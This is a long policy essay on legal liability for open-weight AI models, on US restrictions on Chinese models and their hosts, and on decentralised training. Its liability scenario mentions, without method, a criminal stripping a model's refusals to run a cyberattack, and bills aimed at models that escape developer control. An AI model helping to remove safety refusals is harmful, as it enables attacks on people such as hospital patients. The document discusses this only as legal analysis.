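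Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman seek damages from several manufacturers of a drug that had harmed her, in proportion to their market shares, because she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. That approach helps when a claimant cannot identify which model was used, but not when the harm would have happened anyway. The company's argument that it would have is much weaker if its model was the first free one able to carry out such an attack.

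The patient's family can easily prove *damage*. The hospital may recover less than it lost, because many American courts don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and it is debatable whether encrypted records count as damaged property. If the hospital had ignored security updates, most states would also reduce its award.

### The crime and the altered model

The claim is weakest at *proximate cause*, a further causation requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the careless act. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks that connection, but not if the risk of such a crime is what made the act careless. For example, a caretaker who gives a building's keys to strangers can still be liable if one of them burgles it.

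Liability therefore depends largely on what the company knew. If its own tests showed that the model could attack a company network unaided, it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. If the model had scored poorly on hacking tests and the criminal found an unexpected way to use it, the company would have a good defence. This gives developers a perverse reason not to test, unless courts also treat a failure to test as careless.

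The company can also argue that the criminal's altered model was no longer its own. This argument is unconvincing if the criminal only removed the refusals, because every publisher knows that people do this. It is much stronger if the criminal trained the model on a private collection of exploits and the attack depended on them. A court could ask whether the original weights, with only the refusals removed, could have carried out the attack. Experts could test this, since the original file would still be available.

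### Free software and guns

Open-source licences are written to exclude liability. The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2, provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability in both contract and tort. This would make it hard for a business that downloaded the model and lost money to sue Z.ai. The licence does not bind the hospital, which never accepted it.

Developers of free software have rarely had to pay for attacks that exploited their code. In 2017 criminals stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program. Apache had published a fix two months earlier, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere. Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, and Apache paid nothing. This was sensible because Equifax could have prevented the theft at little expense by installing the fix everywhere.

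Stout (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, suggesting that a company running a model for customers may be able to stop misuse more cheaply than anyone else because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. That is a good reason to expect more of a host than of a publisher when a criminal rents a model. In the hospital's case, nobody could watch the criminal after the download. Only the publisher, before uploading the model, and the hospital, by improving its security, could have reduced the danger.

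The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 generally bars people from suing makers and sellers of guns over crimes committed with them. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting relied on this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in 2025 because its complaint did not show that the makers had aided and abetted those sales.

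Publishers of weights have no such shield. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which VentureBeat (2025) described as the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield in return for transparency about training and specifications. The bill's text, reproduced on Congress.wiki, concerns errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses AI to serve clients, so it would not have stopped the hospital's claim.

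A liability shield like the gun makers' would suit open weights badly, because it would protect a publisher that skipped every test as much as one that tested thoroughly. Even a conditional shield has risks. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, advised California that safe harbours limiting tort liability are "a risky bet" while the size of AI's risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust safeguards.

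### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Lawmakers could make the hospital's case easier by changing what it has to prove about the company. It would still have to prove causation and damage under each of these standards:

| Standard | What the hospital must prove about the company | Main difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It took too little care | Naming a precaution that would have worked |
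| Strict liability | It carried on an activity that the law treats as abnormally dangerous | The publisher pays for harm but receives few of the benefits |
| Product liability | It supplied a defective product | Deciding what a safer design would be, and who answers for alterations |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) sees this as a move towards product liability. The duty would settle the first element of the hospital's claim but leave the other three in dispute.

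Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the main advocates of strict liability for AI, argued in a 2024 article that courts should treat training and releasing some advanced models as abnormally dangerous, as they treat blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for harm even if it had been careful, so a court would not have to identify a missing precaution. Developers would also have to consider whether to publish a model, as well as how carefully to do it. Weil and Arnold argue that liability with the right scope is compatible with innovation and suits uncertain risks, because lawmakers need not know in advance which precautions work.

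The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill on catastrophic harm for American states, which declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. That clause is aimed at models that escape their developer's control rather than criminals who deliberately misuse them. Strict liability also does not cover harms that are too remote, so the hospital's lawyers would still have to argue about the intervening crime.

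Strict liability could also stop releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a university's model brings the public $30 million in benefits, earns the university $1 million and causes $10 million in expected harm. Society gains $20 million from the release, but the university would lose $9 million if it had to pay for all the harm. A company selling access to a closed model can recover more of the benefits through its prices. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes reduces this problem, since most useful models pose little risk of causing one.

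Product liability falls between the two. In many states the hospital would have to show that the company could have used a reasonable safer design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge let claims about the design of a chatbot app proceed as product claims. A bare file of weights is less like an ordinary product than an app is. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would remove doubt about whether weights qualify by making any AI system a covered product. Its definitions, reproduced on Congress.wiki, count anyone who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer. That would make the criminal liable as a developer, which would be of little use to the hospital, but it would also cover a company that altered the model and sold it.

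### The SAFE AI Act draft

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, would create a federal liability rule alongside its safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, the rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule fits the break-in at Hugging Face well, because OpenAI did not intend its model to attack anyone.

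The hospital's case fits the rule less well because the criminal intended the attack. The rule covers the attack if "unintended" refers to what the developer wanted, but not if it refers to what the model's user wanted. The sponsors should specify in the bill which meaning applies, because the two readings lead to opposite results in nearly all cases of criminal misuse of open weights.

The other question is whether a model is still the developer's after a stranger has fine-tuned it. If it is, developers can object that they would be liable indefinitely for changes made by strangers. Amazon, for example, could face claims over a version of Ergo that someone had trained to attack power stations. But if every altered version were exempt, a criminal who began by removing the model's refusals would also end the developer's liability for that version.

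The Future of Life Institute's separate model bill on product liability defines a "substantial alteration" partly as an outsider's modification that materially changes what a model can do. Product law often excuses a manufacturer if someone else's alteration caused the harm, so this definition could excuse a publisher when others modify its weights. A reasonable compromise would keep the publisher liable for what people can cheaply do with its weights, and make whoever adds a dangerous new ability liable for that ability. This would also match the tests a careful publisher should run before release.

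Other bills in Congress deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer of a published model would need to know whether these rules apply when it did not set up the agent or choose its task.

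Federal law could also remove existing legal claims. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections. The Senate negotiators' September draft would instead override state AI laws, according to Stan. Depending on its wording, the draft could block new state liability rules, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bills.

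### When the publisher cannot pay

Liability influences a developer only up to the amount it can lose. If a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million. A developer with $50 million in assets would go bankrupt if the harm occurred, so it expects to lose only 1 per cent of $50 million, or $0.5 million. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages *judgment-proof*.

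This also changes which precautions it takes. The $2 million precaution described earlier, which halves the risk, is clearly worthwhile for society because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. For the developer it saves only $0.25 million. The saving rises with the amount that victims can collect:

| Amount victims can collect | Developer's expected loss | Saving from halving the risk | Is the $2 million precaution worthwhile for the developer? |
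|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| $400 million | $4 million | $2 million | It breaks even |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

Amazon and Meta could pay a $1 billion judgment, but many open-weight developers could not. A large company could also have a small affiliate publish the weights to limit its own liability. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model has almost nothing to lose and may be anonymous.

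Weil proposes awarding *punitive damages*, money beyond compensation, after smaller incidents that could easily have become disasters. In the example, the developer avoids paying $9.5 million of the $10 million expected loss. If such a near miss has a 20 per cent chance of happening, an award of $47.5 million after it would, on average, make up that $9.5 million, and the developer could just afford it.

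Punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay before a disaster, but American law restricts them. If a near miss does $1 million of damage, the punitive award would be nearly 50 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation are constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would relax. Some disasters also happen without a near miss first, which leaves no earlier case in which to award the damages.

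### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy enough insurance before they release a model's weights. In the example, with $1 billion of cover, victims could collect in full and the developer would pay a premium of at least $10 million. An insurer that could verify the $2 million precaution might then cut the premium by about $5 million, so the developer would take the precaution. Cover of $200 million would compensate more victims than no insurance, but, as the table shows, it would still not make the precaution worthwhile for the developer.

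Nuclear power is the usual precedent. American law requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that total. Nuclear plants are much easier to insure than weights because the government knows every operator and can shut down a plant that loses its insurance.

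A developer could let its policy lapse after a year while its model remained in use for ten. The developer would therefore have to pay, before uploading the weights, for insurance that covers later harm. The insurer would have to set a single price for years of misuse that nobody could monitor, with little past data. One model could also cause thousands of losses at once, and insuring many developers would not offset those losses the way insuring many homes offsets separate house fires.

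Insurers are already cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A compulsory insurance law would amount to a ban on release if no insurer offered the required cover. If only a few did, they would decide which models were released, much as a licensing authority would, but with no duty to consider the public benefits. A government could provide cover above some amount, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk and should expect the government to test the models. Weil and Arnold therefore call insurance "a complement to, not a replacement for," clear tort liability.

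A publisher could also use its licence to make hosts pay for claims against the publisher. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses, according to the institute's summary. None of these rules would have much effect on a foreign publisher with no American assets, because a US court would struggle to collect a judgment or enforce the duty to insure.

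### The withdrawn European directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

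Incidents involving AI agents revived the debate in 2026. Risto Uuk told Jahangir in October that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection when large AI companies' experiments caused harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act can lead to fines, but these do not compensate victims, such as a hospital.

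The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, except where its exemption for non-commercial free software applies. It keeps a manufacturer liable for a defect even if a third party's act also contributed to the harm, so the intervening crime would be less of an obstacle to a claim. But only natural persons can claim under it. The dead patient's family could sue a company that published a defective model, while the hospital would have to rely on national negligence law. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help the hospital link a developer's carelessness to what the model did, but the hospital would still have to persuade a national court that the criminal's decision to attack did not break the chain of causation.

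## Restrictions on foreign models and their hosts

A government cannot make a foreign developer get permission before publishing a model abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights from China, and no American official could have stopped the upload. But the United States can decide what its agencies buy, what American companies may use and what American hosts may offer. It can do this mainly through procurement rules, the Commerce Department's power over foreign information technology, the Entity List and economic sanctions.

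### Bans on government use

Procurement bans face the fewest legal obstacles because a government can refuse to buy a product without restricting anyone else's use of it. The main American statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It grew out of a 2017 directive against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency council investigates a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Suppliers have limited recourse after that, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes, though they can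 petition a federal appeals court.

The act also applies to companies from countries other than China. Its first order, in 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies' systems, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the exclusion to civilian agencies in October 2026 (Federal News Network's *DHS bans Swiss cyber firm from federal systems* (2026)).

DHS used the same act against DeepSeek in July 2026 but disclosed the order only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from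 the order's issue to request an exception. If that period ran from 24 July, the date on the order, it ended four weeks before contractors could read the text.

The department's reasons mostly concern the service DeepSeek runs itself. According to Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the department objects that DeepSeek collects personal information about its users and stores data in China, where the authorities can demand it. The order describes possible harm and does not report that any data reached the Chinese government (EconoTimes, *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems*, 2026).

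These reasons do not apply to a copy of DeepSeek V4 that an American company runs on its own machines in Virginia, because the prompts stay on those machines. The department's other concern, that the models may contain malware or other flaws, still applies. Weight files in some older formats can run hidden commands when a program opens them. A model can also write unsafe code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 did so more often when a prompt mentioned Tibet or other subjects sensitive in China, though this may have been an unintended result of training.

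Procurement rules also have to define a Chinese model. Suppose an American company fine-tunes DeepSeek V4 and sells agencies a help-desk tool that runs entirely in the United States:

- A Senate bill would ban the DeepSeek application and successor services that its owner, High Flyer, develops or provides (Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*). The help-desk tool is probably outside that definition.
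- The DHS order covers the tool, because the company developed it using DeepSeek.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would make the Defense Department ban models from ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a banned model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If the tool's buyer were the military, this definition would cover it.

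The definition based on descent is the hardest to evade by renaming a model, but it is also broad. It would probably bar the Pentagon from using Singapore's national model, for example, because that model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Descent through distillation is also hard to prove because a model's weights do not record whose answers it was trained on, so an agency would largely have to trust the seller.

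The federal order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Procurement rules can still influence companies that sell to the government. A state order described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) bars state contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of October 2026, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Even a company with only one federal customer among many might drop the Chinese model for all of them, since maintaining two versions of its software costs money.

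### The power used against Kaspersky

The Commerce Department can also forbid private use. Regulations based on a 2019 executive order let it stop Americans from buying, installing or using information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. It first has to find an undue or unacceptable risk.

In June 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky's software. The company had to stop new American sales on 20 July and stop updating existing copies on 29 September. People who already had the software could legally keep using it.

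The regulations define information technology broadly enough that they probably cover weights. The department could therefore forbid American companies to run Kimi K3, or forbid it only in power stations and telephone networks. But the Kaspersky ban put pressure on users mainly because antivirus software soon misses new viruses without constant updates. Kimi K3 will work as well in two years as on the day someone downloaded it, so a ban on the model would depend much more on companies obeying it.

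### The Entity List

The *Entity List*, part of the export regulations, names foreign organisations to which nobody may send certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. It does not stop Americans from downloading what those organisations publish, which is why Just Security calls the idea of "export controls on imports" puzzling. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, but wrongly describes this as a way to block American access to their technology.

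Z.ai is an example of this limit. The department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

Being put on the US blacklist can make it harder for a developer to get American chips and software for its next model, and cautious American companies may avoid it altogether. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

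### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and restrict dealings with foreigners. The Treasury can then blacklist a company, which generally bars Americans from paying it, signing contracts with it or dealing in its property.

Sanctions on Moonshot could end its sales of API access to Americans and stop large American hosts from signing the commercial agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires. Sanctions on Z.ai would have less effect on GLM-5.2, because its MIT licence requires no payment or separate agreement. A free copy that an American has downloaded may not count as Z.ai's property, and a federal appeals court rejected sanctions on the self-running programs of the crypto service Tornado Cash because nobody could own them.

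IEEPA also contains an exemption for informational materials, which Congress added in 1988 after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. The president may not use the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format and whether or not anyone pays for them. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks.

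No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers weights. A developer's lawyers could argue that downloading a file from China is an import, and that CD-ROMs, which Congress listed, often hold software. Treasury rules generally exclude from the exemption works that did not exist when the parties made their deal, but published weights already exist. The government could reply that people read, watch or listen to most of the things on the list, whereas they mainly use weights to run a program. The same difference weakens the free-speech claim for weights.

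The closest precedents concern TikTok. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to stop American companies from distributing and hosting the app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions because TikTok carries videos and other informational materials. The department argued that it was regulating only business dealings, but the judges relied on IEEPA's ban on regulating such materials even indirectly. By this reasoning, a ban on Moonshot's chatbot would be vulnerable because customers use it to receive text, but a ban on the weights would be easier to defend.

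The exemption also limits the regulations used against Kaspersky, which rest on IEEPA too. The exemption was little use to Kaspersky because its product was a security program. Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

ChinaTechNews reports that within four days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, US officials were considering regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. According to Just Security, officials also suggested declaring an emergency under IEEPA and having financial regulators send warning letters. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms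 to disclose Chinese AI use*).

Technology companies replied with their open letter defending open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among its early supporters (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). According to Just Security, the companies asked the government to let American developers, subject to proportionate safeguards, keep using open models that people elsewhere can already download.

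Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression. The most dangerous of these might be a secret model made only for China's army and security services, so restricting what American businesses use would not help. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not apply to them.

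The statement also proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global, which would require China's agreement. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

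Critics suspected closed laboratories of self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that these laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. It also reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned of *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. Just Security argues that Anthropic's policy would spare Western open models while letting officials ban Chinese ones over unproven distillation claims.

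The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not refute Amodei's argument about attackers. Amodei rejected a ban while conceding it would protect American AI companies from competition, and mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money too. The critics have a better case on distillation, because measures against it mainly benefit companies that sell closed models. The letter's supporters also have interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

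Just Security recommends that American companies take distillation complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This would not work well for weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not cover data sent over the internet. The commission might be able to stop a hard disk containing Kimi K3 at the border, but it could not stop people from downloading the model.

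### What the government has done since

Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had neither banned commercial use of Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Bot Mutiny reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Anthropic tightened its defences and told customers that the changes had cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for government action.

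In September, Congress also advanced a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). This is a sensible way to compete, since it takes nothing away from businesses. But warnings alone are unlikely to persuade many customers while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Amazon's Ergo. American developers would have to offer models of comparable quality and price. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

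The dispute continues. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

### Duties on hosts

Few people have the hardware to run Kimi K3, so most use it through a host. Any ban on business use would therefore depend heavily on hosts, which differ in what they can do:

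| Host | What it could do under a ban | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Download site, such as Hugging Face | Delete the file or block American visitors | Downloads from foreign sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope |
| Cloud company that runs the model | Switch the model off for all its customers | Customers who rent bare machines and load the file themselves |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | Drop the model, or send requests only to hosts in approved countries | Customers who go directly to a foreign host |

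Existing law does not generally require hosts to check models before offering them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users upload, though not from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host unless it knows that content it hosts is illegal and fails to act quickly.

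European regulators have acted against DeepSeek's app, but their actions did not remove DeepSeek's model weights from the internet. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China.

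The 2024 TikTok law is the best American precedent for a duty on hosts. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating a covered app, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. The law covers only apps that let people share content with each other, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover models.

Such a law would have to specify which files a host must remove. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. To find altered copies, hosts would have to compare the weights themselves, which works when the changes are small but not for distilled models.

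Just Security proposes a different condition, that all models, whatever their origin, pass safety tests before entering the American market. It notes that China already makes developers submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Requiring American hosts to stop offering models that fail would make this proposal practical for open weights. Moonshot would not have to cooperate, because CAISI can download a published model and test it, as it did with GLM-5.2.

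### The removal of youtube-dl

Takedowns of open-source code give some idea of how well such a duty would work. The program youtube-dl downloads videos from YouTube and other websites. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America complained to GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, that the program illegally bypassed YouTube's copy protection. GitHub removed the project and 17 copies.

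Users soon posted new copies, and the project's website in Germany kept offering the program. GitHub restored the project on 16 November, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the program did not break any copy protection and a developer removed tests that referred to record companies' music videos.

The takedown did not stop people from getting the program, but GitHub complied with the complaint, and the developers lost their main place to work together for 24 days. Nintendo achieved more in 2024 against Yuzu, a program for playing its Switch games on a computer. Yuzu's developers paid $2.4 million in a settlement and stopped work. GitHub later removed more than 8,000 copies, but other programmers continued developing the program from saved copies.

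Weights are harder to spread than these programs because they are larger. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, while youtube-dl takes up a few megabytes and is small enough to email. However, weights keep working without repairs, whereas developers have to keep repairing youtube-dl because changes to YouTube's website can break it. Removing weights from the main websites would probably reduce the number of new copies, but it would not make existing copies less useful.

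### Which aims a ban could serve

Supporters of a ban on hosting and business use can fairly argue that it does not have to reach every private copy. Suppose that, of every 100 requests Americans make to Chinese open models, 80 go through commercial hosts, 15 go to companies' own machines and 5 go to private copies, including one that belongs to a criminal. If the ban stops 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 15, total use falls by 90 per cent, and the criminal's request still gets an answer. (These figures are invented.) Whether the ban has worked depends on its aim:

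| Aim | Would the ban achieve it? | A narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep American data out of China | Yes, but it goes further than necessary | Restrict services that send data to China |
| Reduce Chinese developers' market share | Yes in the United States, but not elsewhere | Support competitive American open models |
| Keep hidden flaws out of important systems | Largely, if their operators obey | Test models and restrict them in those systems |
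| Stop criminals | Hardly at all | Require hosts to watch for misuse |

Banning American companies from hosting foreign models could even weaken data security. A business that runs Kimi K3 through an American host can keep its prompts in the United States. If the host has to drop the model, some employees may use Moonshot's own website instead.

A ban would reduce market share more reliably, because large companies have auditors and hosts advertise what they sell. Moonshot would also lose any licence fees it earns from American hosts, though Z.ai earns no such fees from GLM-5.2. American businesses would pay higher prices, while their foreign competitors could keep using the cheaper models. A ban that covered researchers would hurt them too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing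 research".

Criminals could get around the ban by keeping their copies, using a foreign host, or renting machines and loading the weights themselves. The ban might inconvenience criminals who cannot run a large model themselves, but it would also move them away from American hosts that could have kept logs and closed their accounts. Law-abiding defenders would lose more than criminals. A ban on business use with no exception for security work would have made it illegal for Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

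## How far decentralised training can go

Most of the tools described so far depend on a company that an authority can give orders to, such as a developer or a host. Decentralised training, which pools machines with many different owners, could in principle produce a strong open-weight model without such a company. Decentralised runs already exist but are still small. Covenant-72B, the largest published by May 2026, used about 2 per cent of the computing that Kimi K3 probably took.

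### Why training normally needs fast links

To train a model on many chips, a developer usually gives each group of chips a full copy of the weights and a different share of the training text. After each batch of text, every group calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes so that all the copies stay identical. The chips may have to update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

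Exchanging data after every batch works inside a data centre because the links between machines commonly carry 400 gigabits a second or more. Over the internet it is far too slow. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Sending that once at 100 megabits a second takes 11,200 seconds, or just over three hours. The calculation for one batch might take 40 seconds, so the machines would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over typical home connections, would take 5,000 years.

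### Letting machines work alone

The usual solution is to exchange changes far less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each round has four steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each participant trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for up to 500 batches.
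3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference to the others.
4. Everyone averages the differences and applies the average to the starting weights. The result is the starting point for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two participants end the round with 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the new weight is 0.92. DiLoCo also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives noticeably better models than plain averaging.

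For the model with 70 billion weights, an exchange every 500 batches spreads the three hours over 500 steps, or about 22 seconds a step. Compressing the data fourfold brings this down to 5.6 seconds, which is tolerable next to 40 seconds of calculation. (Receiving the other participants' changes takes extra time.)

Later methods reduce the delay further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in pieces while training continues. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, divides the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, rounded to 2 bits. Including the 12 bits that record each number's position, a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant keeps a running total of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so little information is permanently lost.

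When participants train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of those copies is worse than a single well-coordinated model. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing power. The loss grows with the number of participants, though it seems to be smaller for larger models.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main decentralised runs that trained a model from scratch, with two ordinary runs for comparison. The compute figures for Consilience, Marin and Kimi K3 come from the 6ND formula.

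| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved suppliers, with up to 14 machines at once |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved suppliers |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone; at least 70 took part |
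| Marin (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | One organisation |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Perhaps 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | One company |

INTELLECT-1 showed that the method worked across continents, but the model was weak. Epoch AI rates it about level with a conventional model from the same period that had 1.5 billion weights and used a similar amount of compute.

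For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group used the results to update the weights. This work suits slow connections because a machine can keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised method may not have been the cause.

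Nous Research, an American start-up, trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Computers on the network share only the most important changes to the model, but they do so after every batch. The checkpoint from the first run scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

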